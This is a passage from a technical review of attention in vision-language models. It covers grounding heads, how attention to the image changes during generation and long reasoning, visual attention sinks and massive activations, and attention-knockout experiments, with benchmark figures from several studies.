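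Training can change these maps considerably. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 to write out object outlines as text, the overlap rose to 0.27 at layer 8 but fell to 0.15 at layer 20. In a version with special tokens and prediction heads for matching phrases to objects, the overlap reached 0.57 at layer 20.

### Heads that locate the described object

In older models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average map is noisy, but a few individual heads do much better. Kang and colleagues found such heads in ten models, selecting them by their attention to the image and the compactness of their maps. They used image-text pairs from RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that each describe one object in a photograph, and left out the first two layers. They sorted all heads by the share of their attention that goes to the image and set the minimum share at the point where the curve bends most sharply. Among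 the heads above that minimum, they marked the ten with the most compact maps for each pair, then ranked heads by how often they were marked.

The procedure never uses the object's true location, so the overlap between map and object is a fair test of the procedure. In all the models Kang and colleagues tested, the maps of higher-ranked heads overlapped more with the object, with a rank correlation above 0.7. To draw a box, they smooth the maps of the top three heads, add them and keep the strongly attended area.

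On RefCOCO's validation set, this method scored 86.5% with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 73.2% with DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, the smallest model tested. The best earlier training-free method scored 65.0%. Shikra-7B, a model fine-tuned to locate objects, scored 87.0%, and the larger CogVLM-17B scored 92.8%. Every RefCOCO phrase describes something in the picture, so these scores don't show where the heads attend when the object is missing. They also don't show that the model's answers depend on these heads.

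### One token at a time

A layer profile usually describes a single token or an average over many. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, followed attention through whole answers in four open-weight models: LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion. In their main task, the model receives a photograph of a fruit and an arithmetic puzzle in text, and has to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle, in a set sentence format. The puzzle is unrelated to the photograph, so it is clear which source each part of the answer needs.

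For every generated token, they separately summed the attention to the image, the puzzle, the instruction and the answer so far, averaged over all heads and layers. From each sum they subtracted its mean over all steps and samples, because some tokens always receive high attention. In one example, the first token of the prompt received about 30% of the attention. They then had Google's Gemini label parts of each answer by their role, such as the fruit's name or the transition between the two tasks, so they could average across answers with different wording.

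Attention to the image peaked when the model wrote the fruit's name, and attention to the puzzle peaked when it wrote the numerical answer. When the instruction reversed the order of the tasks, the order of the peaks reversed too. Attention to the instruction rose at the start and again around the switch between tasks, while attention to the answer generated so far grew steadily. On ChartQA, where the model answered two questions about one chart, attention to the image peaked twice. The peaks were sharpest in late layers, and sometimes in middle ones, and flatter in early layers.

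A peak in attention to the image can reflect the word the model has just written as well as the one it is about to write. For example, attention was high when the model produced "strawberry", and again one step later, when "strawberry" was the input for the next token.

To test whether the peaks matter, Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the image at particular steps. "Lazy" blocking stops only the current token from attending to the image. "Total" blocking also cuts off all the tokens between the image and the current one, so none of them can pass on image information. The table shows the percentage of fruits that each model named correctly.

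| Blocking | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Lazy, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Total, at the words before the name | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Blocking the image at the fruit's name cut accuracy sharply, but blocking it just before the name did no harm, so the peaks mark when these models need the image. The two 7B models lost much more accuracy under total blocking than under lazy blocking, so other tokens must have been carrying image information to the name. The smallest model did worse under lazy blocking than under total blocking, because more of its answers denied that there was a fruit or named something from the puzzle.

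Accuracy under total blocking stayed above zero partly because the models guessed. LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered "banana" for 579 of the 927 images. The Qwen models sometimes corrected their answers later in the sentence, after the block had ended.

Blocking other parts of the prompt helped to distinguish useful attention from idle attention. When LLaVA-OneVision-7B couldn't access the instruction at the handoff, it still named the fruit, but the share of cases in which it gave an answer to the puzzle fell from 83.9% to 0.2%. Blocking the first token throughout raised fruit accuracy from 64.9% to 71.1%, even though that token had a high attention score. An attention peak at the right source doesn't guarantee a right answer either, since the model solved only 3.8% of the puzzles before any blocking.

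Gupta and colleagues also tried strengthening attention on a task where the model has to report both how two objects are placed in an image and how a contradictory caption says they are placed. LLaVA-OneVision-7B attended mostly to the caption for both answers and got both right in 21.3% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched between image and caption as expected and got both right in 50.7%.

They then boosted attention to the image at the first word of the image's spatial relation, and attention to the caption at the first word of the caption's spatial relation. This raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B to 49.8%, Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 28.5% to 37.1%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 53.4%. Boosting attention to the image at every step instead lowered the three models to between 8.6% and 16.5%. The result shows that timing matters, but it is weaker evidence about what attention of ordinary strength does, because the boosts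 are large. For LLaVA-OneVision the effective factor was about 11, which would raise a 5% share of attention to 55%.

### Long answers and reasoning traces

The answers in that study were at most 128 tokens long. In longer answers, attention to the image tends to fade. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, examined QVQ-72B-Preview, a model that writes long chains of reasoning. Its attention to the image was still clear an eighth of the way through the reasoning and then declined. In the individual cases they plotted at layer 16, attention to the image had almost disappeared after about 20% of the tokens.

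Newer models show the same pattern. Sammani and Deligiannis averaged attention over all layers and heads in eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. On four benchmarks, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then fell, while attention to the answer so far kept growing. The curves include every position that at least 20% of the answers reach, so their later parts cover only questions that led to long answers. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) also reports that attention to the image rises early and then declines on four benchmarks, and that the remaining peaks fall on relevant parts of the image.

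Leng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAVE*, examined the layers of Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately and saw the decline throughout the network, but they show only single examples. In one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept attending to its short default system prompt as attention to the image fell, and it eventually repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

Some of this fading occurs because the softmax divides attention among more tokens as the answer grows. Suppose the exponentials in the softmax add up to 20 for the image and 80 for the rest of the prompt, which gives the image a 20% share. If 500 answer tokens then add 0.2 each, the total doubles to 200 and the image's share falls to 10%, even though no query or key has changed. Long inputs have a similar effect. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026) reports that with a context of 32,000 tokens, the image's share was 4.1% in Qwen2.5-7B, 5.1%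 in Qwen3-2B and 3.6% in LLaVA.

Paying little attention to the image late in an answer may do little harm if the model's text already contains the visual details it needs. Sun and colleagues removed the image at different points and had QVQ finish from the text it had already written. They excluded the 30.9% of MathVista questions that QVQ could answer without the image. On the rest, removing the image halfway through lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 40.9%, while removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

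Later access to the image can still help. When Sammani and Deligiannis removed the image after 200 tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 0.6 points on the mathematics benchmark WeMath, but Qwen3-VL-32B lost 5.6 points on the logic benchmark LogicVista. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), showing the model the image again at regular intervals raised accuracy by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning.

### When a model claims to look again

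Reasoning models often write sentences such as "let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether models actually re-examine the image when they write this. They built 800 pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. After a model had reasoned about one image, the researchers swapped in the other image, added a sentence about checking the image again, and let the model continue.

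All 15 models tested did much worse than when they were given the second image from the start. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. The versions trained for long reasoning lost the most accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B dropped 48.3 points in its Thinking version and 17.9 in its Instruct version. Swapping the image where the 235B Thinking model had written such a remark itself gave 35.3%, so the result doesn't depend on the added sentence. When a user asked for the check in a new turn, with the same reasoning still in the context, accuracy recovered to 85.4%.

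To explain the difference, Shi and colleagues compared attention to the image in the 100 tokens before each prompt and the 100 after it, in 100 cases. At layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, their attention score for the image rose from 2.54 to 4.98 after the model's own remark, and from 1.80 to 6.49 after the user's request. They conclude that self-reflection doesn't raise attention enough to make the model use the image again.

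Their figures only partly fit this explanation. At layer 57 of the 235B Thinking model, attention ended at almost the same level after the model's remark (1.20) as after the user's request (1.21), although accuracy was 34.1% after the remark and 85.4% after the request. The gap in attention was larger at other layers, such as 2.41 against 2.85 at layer 55, but still modest. They tested the explanation more directly by doubling the attention weights on the image after the swap. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 36.6% to 54.8%, still well below the 76.0% it reached when given only the second image. Attention therefore explains part of the failure. A user's turn may also change how readily the model contradicts what it has already written.

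### What a profile leaves out

An attention profile shows where attention goes in each layer, but not what information it moves. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* compares different ways of supplying image information to the language model. Two of them had very similar attention across the layers but performed differently. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the information available at each layer, which attention scores don't measure.

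The low attention to the image in late layers could mean that the model is neglecting the image, or that earlier layers have already copied what the answer needs into the text tokens. Both would produce the same attention scores, so telling them apart takes an intervention. When Sammani and Deligiannis removed all image tokens from the last five layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, its accuracy on WeMath hardly changed, at 73.1% compared with 72.3%. Removing them from the last 15 layers lowered it to 52.1%. The model therefore needed the image for many of these questions, and by the last five layers the text tokens must already have held most of what it needed.

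## Image tokens that draw attention whatever the question

In the late layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token is never on the object that the question asks about. A few other image tokens get more attention, whatever the question is. Researchers call these tokens visual attention sinks, after the sinks found earlier in text-only language models, and most explanations of them start from the text version.

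### Sinks in text-only models

In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token of the prompt gets more attention than any other token in 98% of heads, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers*. That token is often only a marker for the start of the text. Full stops and line breaks can also draw disproportionate attention. In Llama-2-7B, the first two layers attend mainly to nearby tokens, and attention begins to concentrate on the first token in the third layer.

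The leading explanation is that a head attends to a sink when no other token is relevant to its function. A head that links pronouns to names, for example, may find no match when the current token is a comma. Spreading its attention over the whole prompt would add an average of many irrelevant values to the hidden state, while attending to a sink with a near-zero value adds almost nothing. The first token works well as a sink because every later token can attend to it.

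Two observations in the survey fit this account. Sinks appear only after a model has trained long enough on enough data, so the architecture alone doesn't produce them. They also weaken when designers give attention heads a gate that can shrink their output, because the gate gives heads another way to add nothing.

Text sinks usually also have massive activations, which *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) describes as values thousands of times the typical size on a few fixed dimensions of the hidden state. A feed-forward network in one of the first layers writes them into the first token, and they persist until the last layers.

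A model can depend on its text sink even though the sink has little content. Methods that discard old tokens from very long texts have to keep the first few, or performance collapses. Short tasks can be less sensitive. In Gupta and colleagues' fruit-naming test, blocking the first token raised one model's accuracy.

### The same image tokens for every word

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) mapped the attention from individual words to image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The maps for "knife" and "cup" differed, as they should, but both also showed strong attention to the same few image tokens, which were unrelated to either word. These tokens stood out for words in both the question and the answer.

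Since the positions didn't depend on the word, Kang and colleagues searched for a cause in the hidden states of the tokens themselves. The unrelated tokens had extreme values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, out of 4,096. The first text token has its extreme values in the same two dimensions, and so do the sinks of LLaMA-2, the text-only model from which LLaVA's language model descends. Image tokens that received high attention for a good reason did not have these values. To separate the two groups, the researchers divide a token's largest value in the sink dimensions $\mathcal{D}$ by the root mean square of all $D$ numbers in its hidden state $x$:

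$$\phi(x) = \frac{\max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} |x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} x_d^2}}$$

They count a token as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20. On the Pascal-VOC dataset, 90.5% of sinks were in the background of the image, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens.

To test whether the model needs the visual sinks, Kang and colleagues used attention knockout, stopping all text tokens from attending to the sinks by setting the logits between them to minus infinity. This barely changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered performance significantly. When the researchers weighted the attention scores by the value vectors, the sinks also contributed much less to the text tokens than other image tokens did.

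The random control is somewhat unfair. The sinks stay largely the same from layer to layer, but the researchers drew new random tokens at every layer, so the control disturbed many more parts of the image. The small effect of blocking the sinks is more convincing than the difference between that effect and the control's.

### Giving the sinks' attention to the rest of the image

If attention on the sinks does nothing, it might be more useful elsewhere. Kang and colleagues therefore propose redistributing it at every layer except the last, without retraining the model.

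Their method first selects heads that attend to the content of the image. It drops heads that place less than 0.2 of their attention on the image. For the others, it computes the fraction $r$ of image attention that falls on tokens other than sinks, and keeps the heads where $r$ is high enough (0.8 for general benchmarks). In these heads it takes 60% of the attention on all sinks, text sinks included, and divides it among the other image tokens in proportion to what they already have:

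$$\Omega = 0.6\sum_{j \in \text{sinks}} a_{ij}, \qquad a'_{ij} = a_{ij} + \Omega\,\frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{m \in \text{other image tokens}} a_{im}}$$

Suppose a head places 0.40 of its attention on the text sink (the first text token), 0.05 on visual sinks, 0.35 on the other image tokens and 0.20 on the rest of the text. Then $r$ is 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875, so the method keeps the head. It frees 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 from the sinks, which raises the attention on ordinary image tokens from 0.35 to 0.62. Only 0.03 of the freed attention comes from the visual sinks, and the other 0.24 comes from the text sink.

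Scores improved on every benchmark for all six models that Kang and colleagues tested, though often by little:

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (questions about objects and their relations) | 62.0 → 63.5 | 64.5 → 64.7 | 63.2 → 63.5 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 50.0 → 53.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 | 63.0 → 65.1 |
| MMVP (images that a common encoder confuses) | 3.3 → 9.3 | 52.1 → 55.6 | 51.3 → 56.7 |
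| Captions with a hallucinated object (lower is better) | 45.0 → 43.2 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 32.4 → 31.8 |

The largest gains are on MMVP, which has only 300 images. Kang and colleagues also chose the method's settings using a random tenth of some of the benchmarks on which they report results, so some of the test data had already been used for tuning.

It was essential to redistribute attention only in selected heads. When the researchers did so in all heads, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce answers and scored 0 on all three benchmarks they tried.

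### Sinks in ten recent models

Zhang and colleagues investigate what makes an image token a sink in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, which is also the source of the late-layer figure for Qwen3-VL-8B. They define sinks by attention alone so that they can test other features against the definition. A visual sink is an image token outside the object's box that gets at least 100 times the attention it would get if the question's attention were spread evenly over the image. A typical V\* image has about 3,300 tokens in Qwen3-VL, so a sink gets at least about 3% of the attention within the image.

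Each model is measured at the layer where sinks hold the most attention, excluding the first quarter of the network. Seven of the ten models have strong sinks, meaning that sinks hold more than 15% of the in-image attention at that layer. The share is 66% in Qwen3-VL-8B, 73% in Qwen3-VL-4B, 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, 76% in Pixtral-12B, and between 63% and 81% in three versions of Gemma 4. It is at most 12% in Qwen3-VL-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and InternVL3-8B. In the seven models with strong sinks, one to five tokens per image receive all of the sink attention.

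The sinks hardly depend on the question. When a generic prompt replaced it, the new set of late-layer sinks had an overlap of 0.73 to 0.92 with the original set, where 1 means identical sets. In the models built on the Qwen3 language model, strong sinks appear about halfway through the network and last until the second-to-last layer. *SAGE* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which the early and final layers attend to nearly the same regions for different prompts, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt.

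### Which features identify a sink

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well six features of image tokens detect sinks. They measured each feature with AUROC, the chance that the feature scores a random sink above a random non-sink image token, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Feature | Mean AUROC over the seven models | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Large hidden state | 0.80 | 0.25 |
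| Small value vector | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Small key vector | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Similar logits from all question tokens | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Cosine between its key and the text sink's key | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| The same cosine, centred | 0.999 | 0.99 |

The first three features come from earlier research and work well in some model families but fail in others. For example, a large hidden state, measured by its overall length, identifies sinks almost perfectly in the larger Qwen3-based models but does worse than guessing in two of the Gemma 4 versions. Kang and colleagues use a slightly different measure, a ratio, but a massive activation raises both.

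Ngnawé and colleagues tested that ratio on 25 models, using 300 photographs for each. In 21 of the models, the threshold of 20 flagged between 83% and 100% of image tokens, so it couldn't separate sinks from other tokens. The ratio compares a token's largest value only with that token's other values, so it is high when those other values are small. The older criterion for massive activations compares the largest value with the median over all tokens and requires a ratio of at least 1,000. It flagged at most 1% of tokens. By this criterion, ten of the 25 models have massive activations on image tokens.

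Massive activations and sinks usually occur together. In nine of the ten models, an image token received at least 30% of the in-image attention in about 97% of cases with a massive activation and in under 1% of cases without one. In the tenth, Molmo2-8B, this happened in only 24 to 34% of cases with a massive activation. Some of the other fifteen models have visual sinks without massive activations, as do the Gemma 4 models that Zhang and colleagues examined.

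### The centred cosine

The feature that works in every family depends on the key. Queries of all kinds tend to have a large product with the text sink's key, which is why the text sink gets attention regardless of content. An image token whose key points in the same direction should therefore get a large logit from most queries too. For image token $j$ with key $k_j$, Zhang and colleagues compute

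$$\tilde c_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar k)\cdot(k_{t} - \bar k)}{\lVert k_j - \bar k\rVert\,\lVert k_{t} - \bar k\rVert}$$

where $k_t$ is the text sink's key and $\bar k$ is the average key of the image tokens. They average the result over the layer's sets of keys.

Subtracting $\bar k$ matters because all image keys can share a component that doesn't distinguish one image token from another. For example, suppose keys have two dimensions, the average image key is (3, 0), and the text-sink key is (3, 2). Without subtraction, the cosine with the text-sink key is 0.83 for an ordinary image token with key (4, 0) and 0.96 for an image sink with key (3, 1). Subtracting the average image key from all three keys changes these cosines to 0 for the ordinary token and 1 for the image sink.

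The median centred cosine of the sinks was between 0.95 and 1.00 in the four strong-sink models with full attention in every layer (the two larger Qwen3-VL models, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B), and between 0.56 and 0.87 in Gemma 4. Other image tokens stayed near 0.

Because sinks are so rare, the AUROC can be 0.99 even when the top-ranked tokens are not sinks. With about 1,080 image tokens and three sinks, it is still 0.99 if ten ordinary tokens rank above every sink. This happens in Gemma 4. If an image has three sinks, for example, a perfect ranking would put them in the top three by cosine. On average, only 7% of such top-ranked tokens are sinks in Gemma-4-E2B, compared with 99% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

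### Removing and creating sinks

A detector shows only a correlation, so Zhang and colleagues edited keys at one layer of each of the four full-attention models, using 20 images. When they removed the component along the text sink's key from the image sinks' keys in Qwen3-VL-8B, the sinks' share of in-image attention fell from 68% to 0. Removing a random direction instead left it at 66%. They also created sinks by giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and those tokens then took between 91% and 97% of the in-image attention.

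Pixtral-12B needed a different target. Its image keys as a whole point away from the text sink, so a key with no component in that direction still stands out, and the first edit only halved the sink's share. The final version of the edit therefore moves the component to the median of the image keys. With $\hat u$ for the direction of the text sink's key, it is

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(k_j\cdot\hat u - \operatorname{median}_{m}(k_m\cdot\hat u)\right)\hat u$$

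The edit applies to image tokens with a centred cosine above 0.5, at every layer, unless more than 2% of the image tokens exceed that threshold. It leaves queries and values unchanged, so an edited token can still pass on whatever content it has. The table shows the results on V\* in percent, with attention averaged over several layers.

| Model | Text sink's share of the question's attention | Most-attended image token is on the object | Accuracy |
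|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57 → 67 | 0 → 47 | 73 → 73 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54 → 68 | 0 → 41 | 73 → 73 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 → 65 | 0 → 72 | 71 → 68 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40 → 51 | 0 → 16 | 50 → 50 |

Most of the freed attention went to the text sink, and none went to the object. The object ranked first more often only because the tokens above it had lost their attention. Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual sinks receive attention that would otherwise go to the text sink.

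The softmax alone would produce much of this result. If the image sinks in a head hold 0.15 of the attention, removing them divides every other score by 0.85. A text sink with 0.57 rises to 0.67, and an object with 0.002 rises to 0.0024. Most of the freed attention goes to the tokens that already have the most, so the text sink's gain doesn't show that the image sinks had diverted attention from it. The shared key direction is better evidence that the two kinds of sink have a common mechanism.

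Accuracy hardly changed because the sinks contribute little. In these four models, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the in-image attention at the layer where they were strongest, but their contribution was only 3% to 16% as long as the heads' whole output. Their value vectors are less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's and point in roughly the same direction as the text sink's.

The edit lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B, which has only weak sinks, from 68% to 61%. In one early layer, it created a new sink that drew nearly 1,000 times an even share of attention. Applying the edit to all but the first quarter of the layers brought accuracy back to 65%, about the same as a repeat run of the unedited model (66%).

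### Gemma 4, where the sinks matter

Gemma 4's visual sinks appear in its sliding-window layers. In those layers, when an image takes up about 1,080 tokens, the question cannot attend to the text before the image, including the text sink. In the few layers with full attention, where the question can attend to the text sink, no single image token dominates.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that image tokens were replacing the missing text sink. They reduced the image to 261 tokens so that the whole prompt fitted into the window. The question's attention to the image in these layers fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and the text before the image received 37–49%. The strongest image token lost at least two thirds of its attention. Shrinking the image also removes detail, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of fitting the whole prompt into the window. The freed attention was also spread over the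 earlier text, with little going to the text sink itself.

Unlike the other models' sinks, Gemma's have value vectors of ordinary length and supply most of the heads' output in these layers. In Gemma-4-12B, the key edit changed predictions for the first answer token more than a hundred times as much as in the full-attention models, and it didn't clear the sinks from the attention map. A few background tokens can dominate the attention maps of both Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL-8B, but a reader can safely ignore them only in Qwen3-VL-8B.

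### Cropping with a cleaned map

Even when sinks do the model no harm, they can mislead anyone who uses its attention map. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a method that lets a model look at part of an image again at higher resolution:

1. Before answering, the model processes the prompt once with the edited keys. The method averages the question's attention in two middle layers and finds the window with the most attention, a third of the image wide and a third high.
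2. The unedited model then starts to reason as usual. Once it has written at least 32 tokens, the method waits for the first point where the model is very unsure of the next token (an entropy above 1 nat).
3. At that point, the method cuts the window out of the original image and inserts it into the reasoning, followed by the words "Looking at this region again,".

This raised accuracy in 39 of the 40 combinations of ten models and four benchmarks. The gain averaged 4.3 points overall, 5.0 on the three benchmarks about small details, and 2.1 on the more varied MME-RealWorld-Lite.

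Cropping accounts for more of that gain than cleaning the map does. In the 28 combinations where Zhang and colleagues ran both versions, crops from the raw map added 2.9 points and crops from the cleaned map added 4.1. The other 12 combinations used Gemma 4 models, always with the raw map. Cleaning makes a large difference in models with strong sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object in 78% of cases with the raw map and 10% with the cleaned one. In models with weak sinks, the two maps gave nearly the same crops. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether the timing of the crop matters, because six of the ten models triggered it on more than 90% of questions and Zhang and colleagues didn't test cropping at a random moment.

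A simpler remedy would be to ignore every image token that receives more than 100 times the even share of attention when reading the map. In the three larger Qwen3-based models, this recovered less than half of the key edit's improvement in locating objects. In InternVL3-8B, 85% of the tokens above the threshold were on the object itself, so ignoring them removed the right answer.

### Does the freed attention help the image?

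Both groups found that models can do without their visual sinks, but they disagree about what to do with the sinks' attention. Kang and colleagues think it should go to the rest of the image. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B by spreading the sinks' attention over the other image tokens. One version did this in all heads, and another only in heads with more than half of their attention on the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the object rose up to 2.6-fold, but accuracy stayed flat in both models and both versions. Redistribution also changed the models' predictions more than removing the sinks did.

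Zhang and colleagues used newer models than the earlier experiment, a different benchmark and another way to choose heads, and they changed attention only while the model read the prompt. The most important difference may be that they moved attention only from visual sinks, while Kang and colleagues also took it from text sinks. As the worked example showed, the text sink can supply most of the attention that the original method moves. The results of changing all heads also suggest that this difference matters. LLaVA-1.5-7B stopped producing answers when both text and visual sinks lost attention, but the two newer models were as accurate as before when only visual sinks did.

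So the benchmark gains that Kang and colleagues report may come from strengthening attention to the image in well-chosen heads, regardless of where the extra attention comes from. The later study by Zhang and colleagues supports their way of choosing heads. In every strong-sink model tested, heads that attended heavily to sinks attended little to the object, and heads that located the object attended less to sinks.

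### Where visual sinks come from

The shared dimensions and the shared key direction suggest that visual sinks come from the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Sinks hold 2% of the in-image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. Gemma-4-12B has strong sinks but no vision encoder, which is further evidence that an encoder isn't necessary.

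The language model alone doesn't determine whether a vision-language model has strong sinks, though. Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B are also built on Qwen3 but have only weak sinks. Ngnawé and colleagues found massive activations on image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose language model belongs to the Qwen2.5 family. Among models that share a language model, the proportion of images with such activations differed by up to 87 percentage points.

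Ngnawé and colleagues explain this by tracing the activations through the network. A feed-forward network in one layer produces a massive activation when its input points in a certain direction. The language model has this mechanism before it is trained on images, but that training determines whether image tokens trigger it. In their example from Qwen3-VL-8B, the first text token gets its massive activation at layer 6 and the image token at layer 16. The image token's activation also depends on the text sink. When the researchers blocked the image token's attention to that sink, its massive activation disappeared in 75% to 100% of images in nine of the ten models, and in two of three images in the tenth.

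The language model produces the massive activation, but the image features it receives largely determine which tokens can trigger it. In nine of the ten models, the token that later became massive was among the 10% of image tokens least similar to the rest of the image in 43% to 97% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. In six models, shrinking the vectors in one quarter of the image to a tenth of their length moved the massive activation into that quarter in 33% to 79% of images. In two others, it didn't move there.

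Zhang and colleagues mention a third possible cause of visual sinks, rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on a token's position, so that attention tends to fade with distance. Position clearly plays a part in Pixtral-12B, where the sink is always at the same place in the grid. Even after the key edit, the image token that drew the most attention in the late layers of every model was on the edge of the image several times more often than chance. But position can't be the main cause in most of the models that Ngnawé and colleagues studied. When they swapped the hidden states of two image tokens just before the critical layer, the massive activation moved to the new position in 63% to 100% of images in nine of the ten models.

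### Do some sinks carry information about the image?

Vision encoders also produce sinks, which may be of a different kind. Luo, Fan and colleagues (*To Sink or Not to Sink*, 2025) found that three to five tokens per image leave the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B with unusually long vectors. In the language model, each of these tokens gets 1.13% of the attention on average, about seven times as much as an ordinary image token (0.15%) and nearly as much as a sink that arises in the language model (1.27%). The encoder sinks have their extreme values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, not in the two that Kang and colleagues use.

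Luo and colleagues argue that these tokens summarise the whole image. They blocked attention to the image tokens so the tokens couldn't exchange information, and converted each one into words. Across 300 pictures of cats, the encoder's sinks yielded "cat" far more often than other tokens did. The researchers then tested the model on 600 questions, giving it either only the sinks or only the other image tokens. The model did well with only the sinks on general questions about simple images, but did better without them on questions about one part of a detailed image.

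In contrast, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that the encoder's sinks are almost the same for every image and carry no information specific to it. For each of 1,000 images, they averaged these sinks as they enter the language model, and the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with one another. Removing the sinks from LLaVA-1.5-7B left its average benchmark score almost unchanged (52.8, compared with 52.7). They also report that the language model largely ignores these tokens, which contradicts the attention figures from Luo and colleagues. Removing the sinks that arise in the language model made no difference either, and the attention they had received shifted to text sinks in the system prompt, as Zhang and colleagues found in newer models.

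High similarity doesn't rule out useful content. If two vectors share a component of length 100 and each has a separate component of length 5 that depends on the image, their cosine similarity is still above 0.99. The removal test shows that the model can work without these tokens, but other tokens may contain the same information. The word test is better evidence that the encoder's sinks hold some information about the main object, at least in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

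How much that information helps a model is less certain. Luo and colleagues moved the encoder's sinks to the front of the image tokens so that all later image tokens could attend to them. This raised four models' average scores on a group of standard benchmarks by only 0.02 to 0.42 points. Training a separate projector for the sinks and a module that controls when to use them raised the average by up to 5.8 points in a model with about three billion parameters, but by at most 0.2 in LLaVA-7B.

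## Experiments that block attention between tokens

Each blocking experiment so far tested one thing, such as whether a peak in attention or a sink matters. The same method, attention knockout, can also trace the whole route image information takes to the answer. Researchers block one connection at a time to find which ones the answer depends on, something attention scores alone can't show.

### How attention knockout works

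Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapted the method from research on text-only language models. Their experiments follow these steps:

1. Run the model on an image and a question, and record the probability $p_1$ of its answer.
2. Choose the source tokens $\mathcal{S}$, such as the image tokens, and the target tokens $\mathcal{T}$ that will lose access to them, such as the question tokens.
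3. Choose a window of neighbouring layers $\mathcal{W}$.
4. Run the model again with the logits between targets and sources set to minus infinity in every head of those layers, and record the new probability $p_2$ of the same answer.
5. Move the window up by one layer and repeat, until it has covered the whole network.

In the notation used earlier, where token $i$ attends to token $j$, the block and its effect are

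$$s^{(\ell)}_{ij} \leftarrow -\infty \;\; \text{for } i \in \mathcal{T},\, j \in \mathcal{S},\, \ell \in \mathcal{W}, \qquad \Delta p = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1}$$

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.56, the effect is −30%. The model would still give the same answer, so the probability can fall sharply without reducing accuracy.

Blocking also changes more than the chosen connection, because the softmax raises the attention scores of the remaining tokens. A head that can't attend to the image loses the image tokens' values and adds more of the other tokens' values.

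The width of the window of blocked layers matters because information can get around a narrow block. A question token that can't attend to the image at layer 10 still carries what it picked up at layer 9, and it can attend to the image again at layer 11. Kim, Kim and Han (2025) saw this in video models in *Map the Flow* and chose a nine-layer window, as Zhang and colleagues had. When Zhang and colleagues varied the width from 1 to 15 layers, wider windows gave larger drops in roughly the same places but also merged neighbouring drops into one. With a nine-layer window, a drop plotted at layer 10 could come from any layer from 6 to 14.

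### From the image to the question to the answer

Zhang and colleagues used six types of question from the GQA benchmark. Three types offer two options ("Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?"). The others ask what two objects have in common, whether certain objects are present, or where in the picture something is. The types average about 920 image-question pairs each, and the analysis covers only those the model answers correctly. The image comes before the question in the input. The table gives the main results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

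| Blocked connection | Where the effect appears | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question tokens to the image | Layers 0–4 | About −60%, averaged over the six types |
| Question tokens to the image | Around layer 10 | About −21%, averaged over four types; less for the other two |
| Last prompt token to the question | Middle layers | Up to about −30% when choosing between two attributes |
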